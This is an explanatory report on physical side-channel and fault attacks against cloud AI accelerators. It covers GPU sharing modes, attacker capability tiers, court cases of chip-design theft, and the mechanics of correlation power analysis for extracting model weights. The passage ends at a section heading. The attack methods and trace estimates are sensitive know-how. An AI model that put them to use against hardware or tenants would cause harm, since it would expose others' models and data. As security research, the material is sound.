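# Physical attacks on shared cloud AI accelerators and the theft of chip designs

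## What is shared on a cloud AI accelerator, and what is a physical attack?

A physical attack on a computer chip exploits the chip's electrical behaviour, such as the power it draws, the radiation it gives off, the way its memory cells disturb one another, or the errors it makes when its voltage drops. AI accelerators are chips built to run AI computations quickly. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's TPUs are another kind, and some clouds also rent out FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Many organisations rent accelerators from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, so their models run on machines that strangers also use. A tenant is a customer whose code runs on a provider's machine, and co-tenants are tenants who use the same hardware, either at the same time or one after another.

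The secrets at risk are customers' models, prompts and data, and the chip maker's design. Customers' secrets sit in an accelerator's memory while a job runs, so an attacker who wants a customer's model has to reach the particular machine it runs on. The design is the same in every copy of the chip, including copies that anyone can buy, so an attacker who wants it can work on any of them.

### From a tenant's program to the chip

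*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tenant's program reaches the hardware on an NVIDIA GPU. The program, which has the lowest privilege, sends its requests through NVIDIA's software libraries to the driver, which runs inside the operating system with full privileges and controls the device. The driver allocates GPU memory and writes the page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to real locations in memory. A memory management unit on the GPU looks up each address in those tables, which keeps one program out of another's data. A small separate processor, running NVIDIA's firmware, starts the device and manages its resources. The page tables are stored in the same GPU memory chips as customers' data, so anyone who alters a page table can reach everything else stored there.

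Cloud providers usually add a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The provider can pass a whole GPU through to one virtual machine or divide it among several. Containers, a lighter alternative, separate programs but share one operating system and hence one GPU driver. Some machines have no hypervisor. For example, Google Cloud rents its A4X Max machines, which carry NVIDIA's GB300 chips, only as "bare metal", with direct access to the server's processor and memory.

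A GPU can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the central processor. Hardware called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can access, but it doesn't check what the device writes there. Lin and colleagues exploited this gap on a workstation GPU, the RTX A6000. With the IOMMU switched on, they corrupted data that the GPU was allowed to write and that the driver trusted, which gave them control of the whole machine.

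### Six ways to share

In the simplest arrangement, the provider rents a whole device to one customer at a time. According to its list of GPU machines, Google Cloud offers every GPU with HBM, the stacked memory used in the main data-centre AI chips, only as whole chips, from the old V100 to the GB300. During the rental, only that customer uses the chip's arithmetic units, caches and memory. But tenants in the same server or rack can still share power supplies, cooling and network equipment. Google rents out the H100 singly as well as in twos, fours and eights, so when a customer rents one, other customers may be using the GPUs beside it. After the rental, the next tenant gets the same chip, with its firmware and anything the provider failed to wipe.

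By default, programs share an NVIDIA GPU through time-slicing. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, explain that each program in turn gets the whole chip for a fixed interval. Two programs never compute at the same time, though they may copy data at the same time. Both keep data in GPU memory between turns, and only the page tables separate one program's data from the other's. The programs share the arithmetic units, caches, memory, power and cooling. On its own, time-slicing separates programs running under one operating system, and in a large cloud those programs normally belong to one customer.

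NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs compute simultaneously on different parts of the chip. Each program has its own address space, but they share memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the large second-level cache. A fatal fault in one program also stops the others, so Schieffer and colleagues call MPS unsuitable for sharing between users. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes a multi-user option that works by "dropping isolation between users". Many companies use Kubernetes to spread containers over machines, and its guide *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for "cooperating workloads". MPS therefore suits a customer running several of its own jobs on one GPU. A smaller provider could still use it to run different customers' containers on one GPU, and Lin and colleagues include containers that share a GPU among their targets.

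NVIDIA markets Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), its hardware partition, for sharing a GPU among strangers. It states that MIG can divide a GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, and that one cloud client "cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Measurements only partly support this claim. Schieffer and colleagues tested an H100 data-centre GPU and found that MIG partitioned memory bandwidth but not power. One language-model training job running alone on the full chip drew 500 to 650 watts. Seven copies running in seven partitions together exceeded the chip's 700-watt limit, and the chip repeatedly lowered its clock speed for all of them. One tenant's load can therefore slow another's work because they share a power limit, although the experiment measured only the slowdown and did not extract any secrets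 from it.

Partitions also share the link between the GPU and the central processor, and even the smallest partition could saturate it in one direction. For GPUs that connect over PCIe, the standard link inside servers, *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) lists PCIe bandwidth as shared, along with the last level of the cache that stores recent address lookups.

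Virtual GPUs are the clearest case of large cloud providers selling shares of one accelerator to customers who have no reason to trust one another. Each virtual machine gets what appears to be its own graphics card but is actually part of a physical card that other virtual machines also use. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025) introduced slices of NVIDIA's L4 as small as one-eighth of a card, with 3 GB of memory. Microsoft rents out NVIDIA's A10 in sixths and does the same with AMD's Radeon Pro V710. Google lists the RTX PRO 6000 in eighths, quarters and halves. Microsoft calls its partitioning "a strong, hardware-backed security boundary". That boundary controls which addresses each virtual machine can reach and how much of the card it may use, but the virtual machines still share the card's one power supply and one heat sink.

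The L4 and the RTX PRO 6000 both use GDDR, the type of memory found in workstation cards and some cloud cards. So at Google, at least, strangers can share a single chip on the cheaper GDDR cards, while customers rent whole HBM chips, which run the largest models. Lin and colleagues attacked a GDDR card in the laboratory but set aside virtual GPUs and MIG, reasoning that both occur mainly on HBM chips, where nobody had yet demonstrated the attack. The fractional GDDR cards now on sale weaken that reasoning for virtual GPUs, though they do not prove that the attack works on virtual GPUs.

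FPGAs differ because a tenant supplies the circuit as well as the program. Two tenants' circuits on one FPGA draw current through the same power wiring, and one tenant can include a circuit that responds to small changes in voltage. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites several studies of this kind, all of which require several users to share one remote FPGA. Customers rarely share FPGAs this way, because the large public clouds have generally rented them whole.

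### Observing, disturbing and ordinary bugs

Physical attacks either observe a computation or disturb it. One way to observe a computation is through a side channel, a measurable by-product such as time, power or radiation that reveals something about the computation. For example, a circuit's power use depends on how many of its elements switch, which depends on the data. Lee and colleagues also describe more direct methods. Memory chips hold their contents for a while after losing power, long enough for someone to move them to another machine and read them, and a probe on the wires between chip and memory can capture the data they carry.

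Fault injection disturbs a computation by deliberately causing hardware errors through the chip's memory, voltage, clock or surroundings. A circuit needs a certain time to finish each step, and that time depends on the supply voltage. If the voltage dips or the clock ticks early, the chip stores a result before it is ready. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can flip stored bits directly. Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly and rapidly opening neighbouring rows, needs no instrument. Such errors also happen without an attacker. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how clouds serve language models, warns that one faulty computing unit can silently corrupt the work of several tenants.

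Observation threatens secrecy, while disturbance threatens correctness and can also expose secrets. Lin and colleagues, for example, flipped bits in page tables and then read cryptographic keys out of another program's memory.

Physical attacks exploit weaknesses in hardware that is working as designed, unlike software bugs, which are mistakes that a corrected version removes. Currents vary with data, and closely packed memory cells interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues conclude that such weaknesses "cannot be simply removed". Providers can add shielding, noise, error correction or distance between tenants, but each has drawbacks.

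Some leaks fit neither description because they come from microarchitecture, the way a chip carries out its instructions internally. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which counts how often the GPU accesses the central processor's memory and moves heavily used data to the GPU. All MIG partitions share the counters and the driver that acts on them, so activity in one partition changes how soon data moves in another. A program in one partition could use these delays to estimate the length of the text a language model was processing in another, with an average error of 4.6 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The leak doesn't involve power or radiation, and a future chip could give each partition its own counters.

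NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the finding a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink. They seem to be right about that, since the partitions share the counters and the driver. This does not settle how useful a prompt's length would be to an attacker.

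### Where the attacker stands, and with what means

The word "physical" describes how an attack works, so the attacker may be remote. Lee and colleagues list three ways to carry out a remote physical attack: power readings that software can request, contention for shared parts of a chip, and sensing circuits on a shared FPGA. Other physical attacks require direct access to the machine.

| Position | Access | Means | Secrets within reach |
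|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tenant | Runs code on a rented device that nobody else is using | Timing, power readings open to software, bit flips in the device's own memory | How the chip behaves internally; anything the provider or earlier tenants left on the machine |
| Co-tenant | Runs code on the same accelerator as the victim | Contention for caches, links and power; bit flips in shared memory; sensing circuits on a shared FPGA | Other tenants' models, prompts and keys |
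| Person with access to the machine | Can approach or open a provider's working server | Power and radiation probes, taps on memory wiring, voltage and clock faults, lasers | Tenants' models and data; keys inside the device |
| Owner of a purchased chip | Has unlimited time and may destroy specimens | All the instruments above, and images of the chip's layers | The chip's design and any secret common to all copies, but no other customer's data |

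The type of memory changes what the third of these people can do. GDDR memory sits in separate chips on the circuit board, where a probe can reach the wiring. HBM is in the same package as the processor, and Lee and colleagues note that this rules out tapping the wires between them. Some researchers therefore trust HBM as much as the chip itself.

An attacker's position does not indicate their money or skill. The usual measure of those is the five levels of "operational capacity" in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, the American research organisation. They developed the levels in consultation with experts and describe them as thresholds along a continuum.

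| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
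| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The highest priorities of the most capable states |

In these terms, an advanced threat actor operates at OC4 or OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's July 2026 follow-up, reproduces the levels unchanged and applies them to research know-how. The levels can also describe who might want a chip design, but neither report deals with chip designs, so the protections RAND matches to each level do not automatically apply to them.

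The levels also don't indicate whether a particular physical attack would succeed. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but side channels were among the subjects they disagreed about most.

An attacker's capacity and position vary independently. A hobbyist at OC1 can become a co-tenant by renting a fraction of a GPU for an hour. A data-centre technician with a grievance falls under OC3 and has little money, but has access that an outside group might spend months trying to get. A state can rent a fraction of a GPU as the hobbyist does, buy chips to take apart, or bribe the technician.

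## What is secret in a frontier chip design, and how has it been stolen?

An AI accelerator's design consists of documents, programs and drawings that different teams, often at different companies, produce over several years. Some parts become public when the chip goes on sale, and others never leave the company that wrote them. The layer of the design a thief wants determines what they would gain and where they would have to look.

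### From specification to factory

Engineers begin with an architecture specification, a written plan of how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, how its parts connect and how fast it should run. The company designing the chip keeps the specification and shares parts of it with contractors. Much of the content becomes public anyway, since makers advertise memory sizes and peak speeds, and Google has published papers on several generations of its TPU. Those papers omit most of the options that engineers tried and dropped, the weaknesses they measured, and the plans for unreleased chips. A rival that obtained these unpublished details could skip some failed experiments, but it would still have to design a chip.

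The instruction set, which lists the operations the hardware recognises and the binary code for each, is probably the least secret layer. AMD publishes manuals for its GPUs' instruction sets. NVIDIA fully documents only an intermediate language, which its software translates into the chip's real instructions. But every compiled program contains those instructions, so outsiders have worked out much of the binary encoding. With the complete list, a rival could write fast low-level software for the chip or build another chip that runs the same programs.

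Two chips with the same instruction set can run at very different speeds because their microarchitectures differ. An accelerator's arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrives late, so a good design gets much of its advantage from its caches, schedulers and memory paths. Companies outline these parts in papers and patents, and outsiders can estimate some sizes and delays by timing programs. The design team keeps the exact rules for how they work secret, and a rival who knew those rules could use them in its own chip.

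The team then writes the design as register-transfer level code (RTL), the source text from which software generates the chip's circuits. With the RTL of a whole accelerator, another skilled team could simulate the chip, change it and prepare it for a different factory, though they would also need licences for the ready-made blocks that designers buy from others. RTL is perhaps the most useful thing a capable rival could steal. Almost no RTL for commercial AI chips is public. NVIDIA has released the RTL of NVDLA, a small accelerator for embedded devices, but not of its data-centre GPUs.

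Engineers turn the RTL into the layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The designer and the factory both hold it, and often so does a third company, such as Broadcom, which has helped Google turn TPU designs into manufacturable chips. A thief could in principle make exact copies from a layout, but only in a factory with nearly the same process, because the shapes follow the original factory's rules. A company that cannot buy from that factory gains much less from the layout. Nobody publishes the layout of a leading accelerator, but every chip physically contains it, and a laboratory can recover parts of it by imaging the chip layer by layer.

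The factory process is the set of materials, temperatures, etching steps and machine settings used to make the transistors and wires. It belongs to the manufacturer, which for most leading AI chips is the Taiwanese company TSMC. NVIDIA and Google receive the rules their layouts must follow, but not the full process. A rival manufacturer could use it to raise the share of its chips that work, whatever design it was making. Analysts who cut chips open can measure the finished transistors, but they can't learn every manufacturing step that way.

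### Firmware, compilers and links

Firmware is the software that runs on the small control processors inside an accelerator. NVIDIA distributes its firmware as compiled files and keeps most of the source code private. Before the chip runs a firmware file, it checks a digital signature that the maker created with a private key. An attacker who had that key could run altered firmware on real chips and bypass protections that depend on the firmware, though the key would not help a rival build a better chip. The chip needs only the matching public key to check a signature, so someone who took the chip apart would not find the private key. They might find other secrets, such as the chip's own key for proving its identity.

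A compiler translates an AI model into the chip's instructions and decides in what order they run and where the data sits. To do this well, it must incorporate detailed knowledge of the microarchitecture, so its source code reveals a good deal about the chip. Google publishes the source of XLA, its machine-learning compiler, but keeps much of the TPU-specific part closed. NVIDIA distributes its main GPU compiler largely as compiled programs without source code. A rival who stole the unpublished source code would gain years of work on making models run fast, though much of that work would suit only the original chip.

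Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so the links between them and the software that divides the work matter as much as any single chip. NVIDIA links its chips with NVLink, and Google uses its own inter-chip interconnect. Google has published the general arrangement of some of its TPU clusters, but the companies that build and run the clusters keep the detailed protocols, server designs and management software private. With these, a rival could get more out of a large number of weaker chips, which is probably most useful to a company that can't buy the best ones.

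### When the cloud provider owns the design

Google and Amazon rent out accelerators they designed, the TPU and Trainium, and Microsoft runs AI services for customers on its own Maia chips. In these cases, the company hosting the tenant's program also owns the chip design at risk. NVIDIA owns the design of a rented NVIDIA GPU, and a spy could simply buy the same chip.

Cloud companies have mostly kept the chips they design in their own data centres, so renting is often the easiest lawful way for an outsider to get access to one. The measurements a remote tenant can make therefore matter more for a TPU than for an NVIDIA H100. Designing chips in-house also puts the design documents on the same corporate network as the staff who run the cloud, who included Linwei Ding.

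### Linwei Ding and Google's TPU secrets

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps GPUs run efficiently in Google's AI data centres, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware as well. In the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors sorted the secrets he took into seven categories:

| Category | What the documents covered | Layers of the design |
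|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and implementation details for the TPU's four main components | Architecture, instruction set, microarchitecture, links |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Architecture, clusters |
| 3 | Software that manages the resources inside a TPU, lets TPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs | Cluster software |
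| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Servers, clusters |
| 5 | Software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs | Cluster software |
| 6 | Specifications for a Google-designed chip component on its SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from the server's processor | Architecture, links |
| 7 | Networking software for the SmartNIC | Links |

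The four components in the first category are the TensorCore, which does most of the computing; the SparseCore, which handles calculations in which most values are zero; the interface to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM); and the inter-chip interconnect. For GPUs, the list covers only Google's own machines and software. Google buys the GPUs from another company, so an employee who copied Google's files could not get the GPU's full design.

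Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) calls some of the material chip blueprints, but the categories prosecutors listed consist of specifications and design documents and do not include RTL, layouts or signing keys. A company with these files alone probably could not have ordered a TPU from a factory, but it could have learned how Google's engineers had solved many problems in the chip and the cluster. Ding was interested in the cluster. By May 2023 he had founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He sent its members a document that described Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

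Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This required no hacking, and prosecutors said it helped him avoid immediate detection, perhaps because the PDFs no longer matched the original files. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files, and the trial dealt with 105 documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, a prosecutor told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. If so, the documents were valuable partly as a way to win over investors.

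Google first noticed in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

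In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, one of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each category. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* put the total at more than two thousand pages. Economic espionage, unlike trade-secret theft, requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the seven theft convictions stand. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

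On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000.

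In October, the US government also restricted American investment in companies linked to Ding: Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

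### The Ghandali indictment

A second case involving Google concerns a phone processor and has not reached a public verdict. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026), filed on 18 February, charges Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali, three engineers who lived together in San Jose. The charges, which remain allegations, are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. Khosravi pleaded not guilty, Courthouse News reported. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of ten years and obstruction carries twenty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

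The Google files concern Tensor, the main processor in Pixel phones. Prosecutors list specifications for its security and cryptography hardware, evaluations of that hardware from before the chip was made, and training material on its components, including a machine-learning accelerator. They also list threat models and attack plans, in which a chip's designers work out how someone might attack it. These could save someone planning a physical attack a great deal of searching, though they would do little to help a competitor make a faster phone. The indictment also covers architecture and microarchitecture specifications for Snapdragon processors, from a company where Khosravi worked.

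Prosecutors describe two routes, file uploads and photographs of screens. They allege that Samaneh Ghandali first sent more than 300 Google files to channels on a foreign messaging app, and that Soroor Ghandali sent more than 35. Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads in July 2023, and the company cut off her access and later dismissed her. After that, according to the indictment, her phone was used over several months to photograph Khosravi's work screens, which leaves no file transfer for an employer's software to log. The FBI found more than 800 photographs of screens showing Google's or the Snapdragon maker's material on one laptop. About 24 dated from the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and prosecutors say at least 19 screen photographs were opened on a laptop there.

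### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

In Taiwan, engineers used the same method to obtain part of a factory process. Chen Li-ming left TSMC to work in marketing at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that from 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information because he wanted to help his new employer supply more of the equipment for TSMC's most advanced processes. The secrets included details of the 2-nanometre process's etching step, which removes unwanted material from a chip.

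Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* describes how the engineer, Chen Li-ming, got the secrets from TSMC employees. In August 2023, Wu Ping-chun opened a file on his work laptop in a meeting room at the company's headquarters, and Chen photographed the screen. In May 2025, Ko Yi-ping opened a file remotely at his home so that Chen could photograph it there. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.

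On 27 April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. A Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee received a ten-month suspended sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), but the Taipei Times (2026) reported that the company could have the fine suspended by paying TSMC NT$100 million in compensation and the treasury NT$50 million.

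Chen Li-ming's sentence was about ten times as long as Ding's, but sentence length is a poor measure of what the secrets were worth. Taiwanese prosecutors used the National Security Act, helped by the foreign ownership of Chen's employer, whereas the American charges that depended on a foreign state failed. The beneficiary in Taiwan was a supplier rather than a rival chipmaker. An equipment company has little use for an accelerator's design, but it can sell more machines if it knows exactly what TSMC needs from them. TSMC also holds its customers' chip layouts, but the reported secrets did not include any.

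### Has anyone stolen a design by physical attack?

No one is publicly known to have stolen an AI chip's design through a physical attack. The people in the cases described here used, or allegedly used, their own access, a borrowed password and phone cameras. Photographing a laptop screen requires someone to be in the room, but it records what an engineer wrote rather than how a chip behaves.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. US law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and if it has value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Reverse engineering a lawfully bought product counts as proper means. Someone who buys a GPU and takes it apart therefore usually hasn't stolen a trade secret, and there would be no prosecution to find. A separate law restricts copying a chip's layout but allows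 studying it.

Tenants have less freedom because cloud contracts commonly forbid reverse engineering, but a provider might never notice a violation. Google could trace Ding's uploads because it logged file transfers. But a program that measures a chip may look like any other customer's job, and no log records what the tenant learned from the results.

Even so, the cases suggest why a spy would try people before measuring chips. Ding copied documents that Google's engineers had written for their colleagues to understand. Someone who measures a chip gets only currents and delays, and has to infer the kind of design from them.

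## How do power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal a computation?

A chip's current varies with its data because of the way digital circuits represent bits. A wire at the supply voltage stands for 1, and a wire at zero volts stands for 0. Raising a wire's voltage takes electric charge, and the charge needed per volt is its capacitance. A wire that keeps its value draws almost nothing. Engineers summarise the power that switching consumes in one formula:

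dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance here is the total for all the circuit's wires and transistors. Frequency is the number of clock cycles per second, and activity is the fraction of the capacitance that charges in an average cycle. The manufacturer fixes the capacitance, and voltage and frequency usually stay the same from one cycle to the next, but activity changes with the data. Writing 11111111 over 00000000 takes more power than writing 00000001 over it, because it flips eight bits instead of one.

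Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun turned this into a general method of attack in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). They measured current with a small resistor in the chip's power line, and noted that switching transistors also produce electromagnetic radiation. The resistor measures the whole chip's current, while a small probe held close to the chip picks up radiation mainly from the circuits beneath it, which helps if only those circuits handle the secret. Further away, an antenna can receive a radio wave at the chip's clock frequency. The wave's strength varies slightly with the data, as an AM radio signal's strength varies with the sound it carries.

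### Guessing a value and checking the guess

A trace is a recording of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions during one run. A single trace often shows when a neural network moves from one layer to the next. Recovering the numbers inside the layers takes many traces and a statistical method called correlation power analysis.

The method needs a step that combines a small piece of the secret with a value the attacker knows, and that value must change from run to run. Nagpal (2024) explains this with the AES cipher in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But an early step of the cipher combines each byte of the key with one byte of the message, so the attacker can test the 16 bytes separately, which takes 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses.

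A neural network has similar steps, because it multiplies inputs by weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the power is proportional to the number of 1s in the product, and the attacker is comparing two guesses for a weight:

| Known input | Product if the weight is 5 | Number of 1s | Product if the weight is 7 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1111 | 4 | 10101 | 3 |
| 9 | 101101 | 4 | 111111 | 6 |
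| 13 | 1000001 | 2 | 1011011 | 5 |

If the chip drew about the same power for inputs 3 and 9 and clearly less for 13, a weight of 5 fits better than 7. Three measurements could easily mislead, so the attacker collects thousands and calculates a correlation coefficient for every possible weight. The coefficient is 1 if predicted and measured power rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 if unrelated. The attacker doesn't know when the chip does the multiplication, so they repeat the calculation for every moment in the trace and keep the weight that gives the strongest correlation at any moment.

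Some guesses are hard to tell apart. Guessing a weight of 10 gives the same predicted counts as guessing 5, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The attacker can usually tell them apart once the chip adds the next product to the running total, because the two guesses then give totals with different digits.

### How many measurements does it take?

The number depends mostly on ρ, the true correlation between the right guess and the measurements. A correlation estimated from *n* traces typically misses its true value by about 1/√n. The attacker is comparing two estimates, one for the right guess (true value ρ) and one for a wrong guess (true value 0), so the difference between them is uncertain by about √(2/n). For a given wrong guess to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, ρ has to be about 3.72 times that uncertainty:

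ρ = 3.72 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 28/ρ²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 therefore takes about 2,800 traces, and detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 280,000, a hundred times as many.

This is only a rule of thumb. With 35,000 candidates rather than two, a wrong one is much more likely to fit best by chance, so holding the overall risk of error at one in 10,000 takes about two and a half times as many traces. Guesses close to the right one also take longer to rule out because they predict nearly the same power. Stopping as soon as one guess leads is risky too. In an attack on AES described in *Success through confidence*, the leading guess was right after 280 observations and wrong after 420.

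### Why parallel hardware weakens the signal

An accelerator runs thousands of arithmetic units at once, so an attacker who predicts one unit's power draw has to detect it among all the others. Suppose 10,000 units draw similar amounts of power while working on unrelated data. Each unit then accounts for a ten-thousandth of the total variation in power. The squared correlation equals that share, so ρ is 0.01 and the attack takes about 280,000 traces, even with perfect instruments. With 100 units, it would take about 2,800.

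Averaging repeated runs reduces only random electrical noise, as Nagpal points out, so it does not solve this problem. The other units repeat the same work whenever the input is the same, so their contribution remains after averaging, and the attacker has to vary the inputs instead.

However, a probe close to the chip leaves out most of the distant units. AI computations also apply the same weight to many inputs at once, so an attacker can use one guess of the weight to predict the power use of many units. If 16 of the 10,000 units use that weight, predicting all 16 together cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of 16. *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, 2011) reports successful attacks on hundreds of other devices, including some complex chips with unpredictable parallel activity.

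### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Three studies have applied these methods to accelerators. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplying units that do most of the AI computation on modern NVIDIA GPUs.

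| Study | Hardware | Position of the probe or antenna | What the researchers recovered | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU (edge device) | Over the chip, heat sink removed | Settings of every layer, 99.91% correct; no weights | One per candidate setting |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano (edge device) | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
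| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano (edge device) | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano (edge device) | Over the bare chip | All 288 weights of one layer | About 100,000 on average |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 (desktop GPU) | 100 cm away, through glass | One weight exactly, two narrowed to a short list | 2 million |

In all three studies, the attacker either owns the machine or is near it. A remote tenant would need a substitute for the probe, such as a sensor built inside a shared chip.

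Kurian and colleagues tested the **Edge TPU**, a two-watt chip for small devices, and not the far larger TPUs in Google's data centres. They wanted to know each layer's type and size, how it steps across an image, and which function it applies to its results. These settings determine how much work the chip does and in what order, so they change the shape of the trace. The researchers ran about 5,500 candidate layers on the same board, recorded one trace of each, and kept the candidate that best matched the victim's trace.

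The attack had to work through the model one layer at a time, because the size of each layer's output affects the trace of the next. Testing every pair of layers would have meant trying about 30 million candidates. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest model tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

The 99.91% is an average over 18 published vision models. The attack made no errors on 14 of them and only small ones on the other four, such as finding 963 units in a layer that had 965. But 17 of the models have branches that split and rejoin, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed each junction, which is a hard part of the problem. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the device. Owners of the many products that use a published architecture would lose little, because the attack doesn't reveal the weights.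 Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, attacked the same chip to recover a model's inputs instead, which on such devices can include medical images.

**The Jetson boards.** In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues used correlation analysis, as described above. They assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture, perhaps from an earlier attack, and had an identical board on which to study where and when the weights leak. They attacked EfficientNetB0, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters, which they set to random values for the test.

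On the Jetson Nano, collecting the traces took ten days, and the analysis then took about six minutes per weight. The Orin Nano needed only about a day of collection, but its 8-bit arithmetic made the deeper layers harder to attack. In those layers, the chip adds four products in a single step, so the attacker must guess four weights together to predict the result. Four weights have more than four billion possible combinations, too many for the team's computers to test.

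The experiment also showed that the number of software threads matters less than the number of hardware units. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once, the first layer used 14 times as many threads. The number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000, because the chip still ran a limited number of threads at any moment.

Tensor Cores handle many more products in parallel, which makes any single product harder to pick out. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 different sets of inputs, so in *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted power of all 16 results. This reduced the average number of traces needed to about 100,000, though one passage of the paper gives 300,000. Combining three moments at which the chip used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000 in one example. The target was a small two-layer network, and the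 researchers chose inputs that were mostly zero so that each result depended on one unknown weight.

### The signal at one metre

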